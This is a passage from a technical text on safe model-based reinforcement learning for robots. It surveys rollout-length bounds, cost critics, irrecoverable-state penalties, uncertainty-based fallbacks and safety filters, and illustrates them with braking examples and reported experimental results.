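If violations on the real robot are unacceptable, the designer can at least estimate how often the policy fails in simulation. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (August 2026) use *statistical model checking* for this in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. The method simulates runs with random starting states and disturbances and checks each run for violations. About 460 runs without a violation give 99% confidence that the chance of one is at most 1% per simulated run.

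If the check finds a violation, their training method adds that scenario to the training set and tries again. Once the policy passes, the method expands the set of starting states and repeats the process. They compared the final policy with policies from several standard learning methods, all trained with domain randomization. The table gives the share of simulated runs with a violation.

| Method | Cart-pole, small region | Cart-pole, large region | Quadrotor, small region | Quadrotor, large region |
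|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety constraint | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC with a constraint on cost | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| Training with checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison favours the last method, which trained until it passed this test and used up to 1,000 processor cores. It still shows that a policy trained with randomization and a cost constraint can fail often, even in simulation. A limit of 1% per run may also be too loose, because a robot that makes 100 trips a day could average one violation a day and still satisfy it.

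Curcio and colleagues then flew a physical quadrotor in an indoor cage, with a large fan blowing on it in some tests. The policies that had passed the check completed the course. A conventional controller with a safety proof failed in the wind because the proof relied on a simplified linear model of the aircraft. The hardware tests measured tracking error and completion time, so they don't show how often the learned policies would break a limit.

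The certificate covers only the simulator and the scenarios that the checker samples from. Policies from the first stage of training had also passed the check, over a smaller set of starting states. In later tests, one of them failed to balance the cart-pole. Neither of the two first-stage quadrotor policies completed the course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one of them crashed.

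## Shorter predictions as a remedy

Prediction errors have less time to grow in a short rollout, and an optimizer has fewer of them to exploit. But a short rollout can also end before it reaches a hazard. Designers who shorten their predictions therefore need another way to account for later hazards.

### Branching from recorded states

MBPO, the algorithm from *When to Trust Your Model*, does not roll out whole episodes in the model. Its rollouts branch off from states that the real robot has visited, in a repeated cycle:

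1. Fit several networks to all the transitions recorded so far.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment and record what happens.
3. Pick many recorded states at random and predict k steps from each, using the current policy and a randomly chosen network at every step.
4. Train the policy and its critic on the predicted transitions, with 20 to 40 updates per real step.

A rollout can start from step 700 of a recorded run, so the policy can practise the late part of a task without the model having to predict the first 700 steps. In the earlier example with a one-step error of 1 mm and a stretching factor of 1.1, the error is at most 6 mm after five steps and 1.16 metres after 50. WoVR similarly starts some video rollouts near the point where the policy usually fails.

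### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

Janner and colleagues bound how much a branched rollout can overstate a policy's reward. Combining two of their terms gives

true total ≥ branched total − 2r_max [ γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k ε_m/(1 − γ) ].

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π measures how much the current policy's actions differ from those of the data-collecting policy, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the current policy. Both ε terms use total variation distance. The branched total is for a run that follows the data-collecting policy in the real environment and then the current policy for k steps in the model.

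The first term shrinks as k grows, because a longer branch shows more of what the new policy does. The second term grows in proportion to k, because each extra step relies on the model once more. Adding a step tightens the bound as long as

ε_m < γᵏ ε_π.

If ε_π is 0.1, ε_m is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the best prediction length is 69 steps. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound at that length is about 1,690, while the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. So the formula explains the trade-off, but the bound is too loose to use as a safety margin.

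In the first version of the bound, the best rollout length k was zero, which meant not using the model at all. This was because the bound estimated the model's error under the new policy as its error on the old data plus 2ε_π, which is always larger than ε_π. Janner and colleagues then measured how model error grew as a policy moved away from its training data. Error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, and they used this result to justify short rollouts.

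In 2019, MBPO learned to control a simulated four-legged robot as well after 300,000 training steps as SAC, which uses no dynamics model, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the model's rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from.

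They also checked for model exploitation by comparing a trained hopping policy's returns in the model and in the real simulator. The returns were highly correlated, and on other tasks the model tended to underestimate the return. Underestimating is safe for reward but not for cost, and these tasks had no costs, so the experiments could not show which way the model would err on cost.

The best rollout length depends on the model. In the offline experiments in *Reinforcement Learning*, agents using one-step models did best on most tasks with one or two predicted steps, whereas the diffusion model described earlier remained useful at 31 steps. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that longer rollouts produced better robot policies throughout the range tested. This may be because the policies earned a reward only for finishing the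 task, and longer rollouts reached the end more often.

### Short-sighted policies

A rollout of length zero has no model error, but a policy trained on such rollouts learns nothing about the consequences of its actions. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) gives an example from simulated running robots whose reward is their speed minus a penalty for effort. Effort is penalized immediately but produces speed only at the next step, so a policy trained only on immediate reward does nothing.

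They describe rollout length with a second discount factor β, smaller than γ, which gives an effective length of 1/(1 − β). With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, the factor that multiplies the model error in their bound falls from 9,900 to 900. They also point out that the bound in the earlier work uses total variation distance, which suits random dynamics but not the deterministic simulators in that work's experiments. Their analysis covers both cases and also favours short rollouts.

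A shorter planning horizon can improve a policy even when computation is unlimited. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) compare shortening the horizon to limiting a statistical model's complexity to prevent overfitting. With a discount factor of 0, the shortest horizon, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the dynamics are. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be optimal under some dynamics. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, their number rises from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies. Errors in the estimated dynamics then have more influence on the choice, and the optimizer has more chances to pick a policy that looks good by luck.

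In tests on randomly generated problems, every policy was judged with a discount factor of 0.99. When the model came from little data, planning with a lower discount factor gave better results, and the best discount factor for planning rose as the data increased. However, the loss from planning with a lower discount factor can be large. Even with a perfect model, the bound on the loss from using 0.9 instead of 0.99 is 90, when the largest possible total reward is 100.

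Lowering the discount factor also changes what a safety limit covers. A crash 40 steps away keeps 67% of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only 1.5% at γ = 0.9. The safe horizon discussed earlier has the same drawback.

### A crash beyond the last predicted step

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing in the road 30 metres ahead, the car will hit them after 2 seconds at 10 metres per second, even with full braking.

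A five-step prediction with steps of 0.1 seconds covers half a second, in which the car travels at most 10 metres if it doesn't accelerate. Every such plan ends at least 20 metres from the pedestrian, so the predicted cost is 0 even with a perfect model. If the car holds its speed, a collision first appears in the prediction when the pedestrian is 10 metres away. Braking at that point only reduces the impact speed to about 17 metres per second.

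The planner has to predict 40 steps ahead, the time the car needs to stop, to detect every such crash while it is still avoidable. The stopping time depends on how hard the real car can brake. On a wet road where it can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 80 steps. A designer who chose the horizon using a model trained on dry roads would make it half as long as the wet road requires.

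### What the critic has to supply

A cost critic can fill this gap by estimating the cost still to come after the last predicted step. In the example, an accurate critic would assign a high cost to being 30 metres from a pedestrian at 20 metres per second. The planner would then avoid that state without predicting the collision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes MBPO as using the model for a short window around visited states and the critic for the long-term consequences.

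The shorter the rollout, the more the result depends on the critic. If a policy incurred the same cost at every step, a five-step prediction at γ = 0.99 would contain only 5% of the discounted total, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. As described earlier, cost critics tend to underestimate, and the error can build up from one state to the next. If each training target is 2% too low and the critic learns one step at a time, its estimate 40 steps before the crash includes only 45% of the crash's cost, leaving aside discounting. If the targets span five predicted steps, the error compounds only eight times over the same distance, and the estimate includes 85% of the cost.

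Short rollouts can also create errors in the critic. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses the *edge-of-reach* problem, which arises when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The critic's estimate for the last state of a rollout becomes part of a training target, but if no rollout continues from that state, nothing corrects the estimate. The critic can then greatly overestimate reward. A cost critic could underestimate cost for the same reason, and the policy would then learn to end its rollouts in states that wrongly look safe. The study's remedy is to continue each rollout until the model becomes too uncertain, which also gives the critic's final estimate less weight.

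Short rollouts may never give the critic an example of the hazard. A loading-dock robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 50 centimetres in five steps of 0.1 seconds. If the operator always turned back a metre before the painted strip, no five-step rollout that starts from a recorded state can reach the strip at that speed. A critic trained only on these rollouts gets only zero costs, however accurate the dynamics model is.

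### Penalizing states that are already doomed

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. The car 30 metres from the pedestrian is in such a state. The designer has to specify which states are violations but not which are irrecoverable, since that depends on the dynamics.

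The main assumption is that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, H* is about 40. The assumption excludes slow failures, such as a chemical reactor that is certain to overheat but may take hours.

Their method treats a violation as permanent, with a reward of −C at every later step. An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn the maximum reward r_max for at most H* steps before the penalty begins, while an agent that stays safe earns at least the minimum, r_min, forever. With deterministic dynamics, the safe choice is always better if

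C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.05 for H* = 5, 0.49 for H* = 40 and about 151 for H* = 500. A designer who assumed 5 steps for the car might choose C = 0.06. Driving on towards the pedestrian could then earn a total reward of up to 29, more than a cautious policy that earns little reward.

Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to learned models that predict a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent can plan for the worst state in it. Then, if some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the least a safe agent could earn, the action the agent chooses is safe. Far from the data, the set may have to be so wide that no action meets this condition, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

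Their practical algorithm, SMBPO, adds the penalty to MBPO and uses ten-step rollouts. The theorem doesn't cover SMBPO because it averages over the networks' predictions. Planning for the worst prediction was too cautious and hampered exploration. They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. SMBPO's reward was similar to or higher than that of four safe learning methods without dynamics models, and it had a fraction of their violations during training. It also had fewer violations than plain MBPO. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

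These results support the penalty more strongly than the choice of ten steps. Thomas and colleagues did not know H* for the robots, and ten steps worked only slightly better than five. Much of the foresight may have come from the critic. The robots also had to violate the constraint many times before they learned to avoid it, and the method has no cost budget.

### Stopping where the models disagree

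A fixed prediction length is too long in states where the model is inaccurate and needlessly short in states where it is accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore set the planning horizon for each state using a learned estimate of how much error would accumulate there.

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, apply a similar idea to a CMDP. At each step of a rollout, they measure the disagreement among several networks as the average KL divergence between pairs of predictions. They end the rollout when the total disagreement reaches a limit. With a limit of 1, a rollout with a disagreement of 0.05 per step can last 20 steps, and one with 0.25 per step can last four. The designer sets the limit by choosing an initial rollout length and measuring how much disagreement accumulates over it in an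 early model. When average disagreement is high, the algorithm also trains on a larger share of real data.

They tested the method, CMBPO, on three simulated tasks with handwritten costs, such as one for coming too close to a wall. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method incurred in training before it reached a set reward within the cost limit.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
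|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot between walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Running robot behind a moving obstacle | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Four-legged robot on a circular track | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

The lower totals come from faster learning, not from safer behaviour at each step. During training, CMBPO kept to its cost limit slightly less consistently than the model-free methods, but it needed 10 to 20 times less data. Zanger and colleagues attribute the extra violations to poor early value estimates, which especially affect short rollouts. When they replaced the adaptive rollout length with a fixed schedule, value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. CMBPO performed poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the agent sees only part of the state.

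*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) presents MACURA, an algorithm that ends a rollout at the first step where disagreement passes a threshold, or after ten steps. MACURA adjusts the threshold during training. In each round, it measures disagreement at the first step of many rollouts that start from recorded states, and finds the value that 95% of these measurements stay below. The threshold is the average of this value over all rounds so far, multiplied by a factor that the designer chooses.

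On standard simulated robots, MACURA learned faster than MBPO and reached higher rewards on most tasks. Part of the gain came from exploration, because only MACURA added random variation to its actions in the main comparison. Without that variation, MACURA's performance on a simulated humanoid dropped substantially.

Learning was unstable when the threshold was too high, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to model exploitation. To their surprise, it was also unstable when the threshold was too low. They suspect that the remaining rollouts were too similar and that the critic overfitted to them. A designer therefore can't just choose the strictest threshold to be safe.

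None of the MACURA tests had a safety constraint, and MACURA's stopping rule alone would not enforce one. When a rollout reaches unfamiliar states, the algorithm discards the uncertain step and stops, but it adds no penalty, so the policy gets no signal that those states might be dangerous. Errors that all the networks share also don't trigger the rule.

### Replanning from a fresh observation

Because an MPC controller starts each plan from a fresh observation, it can use short predictions without letting errors in the robot's position accumulate.

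*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) provides evidence that such a planner need not exploit its model. The method takes five action sequences from a trained policy, improves each by following the model's gradient, executes the first action of the best sequence and then replans. Gradient-based planning is prone to model exploitation, but predicted and actual returns differed little on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning kept the differences small.

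The optimizer in this test was also weak. It took only one gradient step per plan, starting from actions already likely under the policy, so it had little opportunity to find the model's errors. The result shows that exploitation isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show what a more thorough search would find, or what would happen under a cost limit, which the task didn't have.

Their other experiments show the limits of short horizons. An earlier gradient-based planner that looked only one step ahead scored lower than the policy alone on three of four tasks. On a task with a running dog, where the planner looked three steps ahead and relied on a critic for the rest, episodes with larger critic errors had lower returns. Longer horizons didn't always help either, possibly because the model was less accurate over them.

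Replanning can't reveal a hazard that the model always leaves out. If the encoder omits a steel bolt each time it converts a camera image into a state, every new plan starts from a state without the bolt.

A new observation can also reveal an error too late. Suppose the dock robot is moving at 2 metres per second, and its model predicts a stopping distance of 34 centimetres when the true distance is 68. The planner starts to brake 34 centimetres from the strip. A tenth of a second later, the robot is moving at 1.7 metres per second instead of the predicted 1.4. Starting from that observation, even the faulty model predicts that the robot will run 9 centimetres into the strip. But the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so no new plan can keep it out of the strip.

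## Switching to a safer controller when the model is doubtful

On the wet floor, the dock robot needs 68 centimetres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it starts braking at least that far from the strip, it will stay out, even if its model still predicts a stopping distance of 34 centimetres. A *fallback* is meant to make it brake in time. It consists of a signal that the model may be wrong, a threshold above which the signal counts as an alarm, and a backup controller that is safe when started from the state the robot has already reached.

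### How a fallback fails

A signal for switching controllers is useless if it stays low while the model is wrong. For example, several networks trained only on dry concrete may all predict a stopping distance of 34 centimetres on a wet floor, where the true distance is longer. Because the networks agree, a signal based on their disagreement stays low and doesn't trigger the switch to the safer controller.

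Raising the threshold for switching reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. If the threshold catches every dangerous decision but also triggers on 1% of the safe ones, the robot stops about every ten seconds, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real. With a higher threshold, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another 20 centimetres for every tenth of a second that a real alarm is delayed.

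Even a correct alarm can come too late for the backup controller to prevent a violation. If the alarm goes off 50 centimetres from the strip, the robot still crosses the line at about 1 metre per second, even with full braking on the wet floor. Stopping also isn't always an option. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022), doing nothing was enough to stop a simulated running robot, but a pitch-control task needed a learned backup policy.

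Some designs check before every action that the backup controller could still keep the system safe afterward. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) stores a plan that ends in a set of states known to be safe, and follows that plan whenever it can't find a new one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed number of steps under the backup controller. Both filters need a model to predict what will happen under the backup, so if the model is wrong about braking, the filter can approve an action that leaves too little room to brake.

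### The escape policy of E4

In E4, Bossens and Bishop use visit counts to decide when to doubt the model, and the escape policy serves as the backup controller. In unknown states, meaning those it has not visited often enough, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least until it has to switch to the escape policy.

They compute the escape policy under pessimistic assumptions. Every step in an unknown state costs the maximum, c_max, and the transitions are the worst that the data still allow. The agent switches to the escape policy as soon as

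cost so far + worst-case cost of escaping from the next state ≥ d′ − c_max,

where d′ is the part of the budget set aside for the trip, and later costs count for less through discounting. Subtracting c_max leaves room to pay for one more action, so the agent turns back while it can still afford to. In the worked example, d′ comes to 17.53 on one trip, which pays for 21 steps at the maximum cost of 1. Getting back takes three steps, so the agent can explore for at least 18.

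This rule doesn't need an accurate model of the unknown states, as long as the true dynamics are consistent with the data. But the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average. A robot that has driven off a ledge can't drive back up, so the guarantee doesn't cover the accident that matters most on the dock. With little data, there may also be no escape policy that returns in time under the worst dynamics consistent with the data.

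### Switching on predicted cost

A simpler signal is the world model's predicted cost. *Nightmare Dreamer*, by Oseni, Wang and colleagues, trains two policies inside a Dreamer-type model. The control policy maximizes reward, while the safe policy lowers cost and otherwise imitates the control policy. At each step, the agent simulates continuing with the control policy, adds up the predicted costs, and uses the safe policy if the total exceeds the budget.

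The tests used simulated tasks in which a point or a car has to circle an area without crossing a boundary. With only camera images as input, the method reached almost no safety violations within a million steps, while the model-free methods it was compared with were given ten million steps. The tests included no other model-based method and no physical robot.

The switch relies on the same model whose errors it is supposed to guard against. If the model predicts a cost of 0.1 for each step in the painted strip instead of 1, a plan with ten steps in the strip appears to cost 1, and an agent with a threshold of 5 doesn't switch. The safe policy was trained in the same model, so it may not avoid the strip either. The threshold must also suit the length of the prediction. With costs of 0 or 1, the current step and 15 predicted steps add up to at most 16, so an agent that compared this total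 with an episode budget of 25 would never switch.

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), the agent switches between a planner that looks three steps ahead and a learned safe policy. It executes the planned action only if its critics rate that action no lower for reward and no higher for cost than the policy's choice. Otherwise, it follows the policy.

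The planner also uses a relative threshold. It rejects a candidate plan if the plan's estimated cost exceeds the average for plans sampled from the policy. Fixed thresholds had either stopped the agent from exploring or let violations rise steeply. But a relative threshold doesn't enforce a budget. If the critics estimate a cost of 30 for the policy and 28 for the plan, the plan passes even when the budget is 25.

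In tests on Safety-Gymnasium, planning worked best where the dynamics were simple, and the policy learned faster on a four-legged robot. Switching between them generally did better than either alone, and more than 60% of actions came from the planner. After five million steps, the average cost per episode on seven tasks was between 0.3 and 5.4, compared with 34 to 179 for TD-MPC2, which ignores cost. But during training, the agent accumulated a total cost of roughly 50,000 to 140,000 on each task. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations as a limitation.

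They also describe the safe policy as unaffected by the world model's prediction errors, but it was trained using states that the model predicted. The critics and the planner use the same latent states, so a hazard missing from those states would also be missing from the comparison.

In *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters*, Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025) present CASE, a method for reducing constraint violations during learning. It combines a policy trained under constraints with a planning-based safety filter that serves as the backup. They report fewer such violations than with other recent constrained model-based methods. Because the backup relies on planning, it still needs a model that predicts the hazard correctly.

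### When networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement among several networks is the usual measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty due to lack of data. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this disagreement tracks rollout error in Dreamer-type models. They trained the models on four simulated tasks, started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, and compared the predicted body positions with those the simulator produced under the same actions.

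When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, the networks' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the position error kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift towards parts of the latent space that the training data covered well, where the networks agreed even though the real robot was in a different state. The models also predicted too much reward. When a model of physical state was tested on a similar running robot, its predictions instead became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

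Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation, not a definitive finding, because it rests on two-dimensional projections of the latent space. The mismatch between disagreement and error has stronger evidence, since each average covers 500 rollouts. Because of this mismatch, an alarm that checks only the end of an imagined plan may miss a warning visible in the first few steps.

### Comparing predictions with observations

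In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure the distance at each step between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. This signal doesn't require predictions from other networks. A large distance shows that the model's latest prediction was wrong, however confident the model was.

Cao and Bansal's system builds on a latent safety filter, which learns a value V for each state. A negative V means the robot will fail whatever it does next. An ordinary filter switches to a safe policy when V at the predicted next state falls to a threshold. Cao and Bansal's filter instead finds the lowest V in a neighbourhood of that state and compares it with the threshold.

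A method called *adaptive conformal inference* uses recent errors to set the radius of the neighbourhood. The radius starts at the largest value that earlier calibration runs support. Later it follows a percentile of the observed errors, initially the 80th. The percentile rises by 4 points when a new error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point otherwise, so the radius settles where about one error in five exceeds it.

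The first test of this filter used a simulated car whose model had not been trained on a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. Three other filters let it crash. One was UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters*, which treats a state as unsafe if several networks disagree about it. The networks agreed as much inside the zone as outside it, so UNISafe raised no alarm until the collision.

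Cao and Bansal tested safety filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its images. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any method, but it often raised an alarm, switched to the safe policy and stalled. Cao and Bansal's own filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the other two filters. It also left some tasks unfinished, because the main controller had never learned to resume from where the safe policy left the arm.

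A test on a physical arm used 480 runs to replay recordings of a task in which the arm tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed recordings. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued most of them. With delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many as the next best. Each delayed image probably looked like those the networks were trained on, so their predictions would not have disagreed.

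The new filter's formal guarantee is weak. With the hardware settings, there is a 75% probability that the error stays within the radius on at least 44% of the steps in a ten-second run. The guarantee doesn't cover failures, and it assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs. The signal also arrives only after a wrong prediction. The dock robot's braking model shows no error while the robot cruises, and an error that appears when it brakes beside the strip comes too late. Briefly testing the brakes in the middle of the dock would produce the signal earlier.

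### Uncertainty about states and the risk of a collision

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a paper from a workshop at the ICML conference, gives the strongest evidence against using uncertainty as a warning of danger. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with a 32-beam laser rangefinder. An MPC planner scored 50 action sequences of ten steps each by

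distance to the goal + λ × risk,

plus a small charge for effort. Wang kept the model and planner the same and changed only the measure of risk. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight λ | Model uncertainty | Predictor trained on past collisions | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
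| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalizing uncertainty made collisions more frequent, while each of the other measures reduced them by nearly half or more. Wang attributes the increase to the difference between uncertainty about the next state and the risk of crossing a limit. If a model's prediction that the robot will hit a forklift has low uncertainty, but its prediction of where the robot would end up on an empty floor has high uncertainty, a planner that penalizes uncertainty will favor the path that hits the forklift.

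The measurements fit this account. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, because the moving obstacles were easy to predict once the robot had seen them. When a state that led to a collision was compared with one that did not, uncertainty was higher in the collision state 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wang recommends running this check on recorded outcomes before using any signal, and rejecting signals that score below 65%.

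The reductions are better established than the increase. With 200 episodes per setting, independent samples would differ by 8 points or more about 8% of the time by chance. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles in every setting, which should make the comparison more precise, and the rate rose at both weights. But the paper's paired test compares uncertainty with the collision predictor, where the difference is much larger, so it doesn't test the increase.

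The planner's score also had no term for collisions apart from the risk measure. When that measure was uncertainty, nothing in the score discouraged collisions, whereas the other three measures all did. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty can't replace a collision cost. It doesn't test uncertainty as an extra margin on that cost, which is how a designer working with a CMDP would normally use it.

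The successful signals also depend on the model. The planner computed the distance from the robot's *predicted* positions to the nearest obstacle, using the obstacles' current positions. This worked in an arena where the main danger was an obstacle in the way. On the wet dock, the predicted position is wrong, so a plan could show 30 centimetres of clearance and still end in the strip. The collision predictor needs recordings of collisions. Its success is hard to explain from the paper's description, because its inputs are the robot's own position, speed and action, yet the obstacles were in new random places in every episode.

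Wang limits the claim to robots that see only part of their surroundings and face sudden costs, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better in smoother, fully observed tasks. The study covers penalties in a planner's score, so it is relevant to switching only for what it shows about the quality of the uncertainty signal.

### Where uncertainty has helped

Uncertainty has worked better when designers add it to an estimate of cost or failure. CAP and SPiDR do this, and both kept to their cost limits better than the same kind of training without the uncertainty penalty. *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains a filter to avoid both failures and states where its dynamics model is uncertain. On a cart-and-pole task and a simulated walking robot, it had about a hundredth as many failures as earlier methods. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement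 Learning* also gives its planner separate penalties for predicted cost and uncertainty.

In these designs, the cost term keeps the robot away from known hazards, and the uncertainty term keeps it away from places where the cost estimate might be wrong. A planner with both would avoid Wang's forklift, because the model confidently predicts the collision. The uncertainty term only helps if it rises where the model is wrong. It rose when the arm jerked the tomato, a movement unlike the training data, but not in the slippery zone or when images were delayed.

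For the dock, a designer could combine a measured distance with a pessimistic assumption about the brakes. If the friction coefficient might be as low as 0.3 and the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres per second should start to brake 88 centimetres from the strip. If the coefficient is 0.6, the robot stops 34 centimetres short and loses a little time. If the floor is icy and the coefficient is 0.15, it slides 68 centimetres into the strip, even though the distance sensor was accurate.
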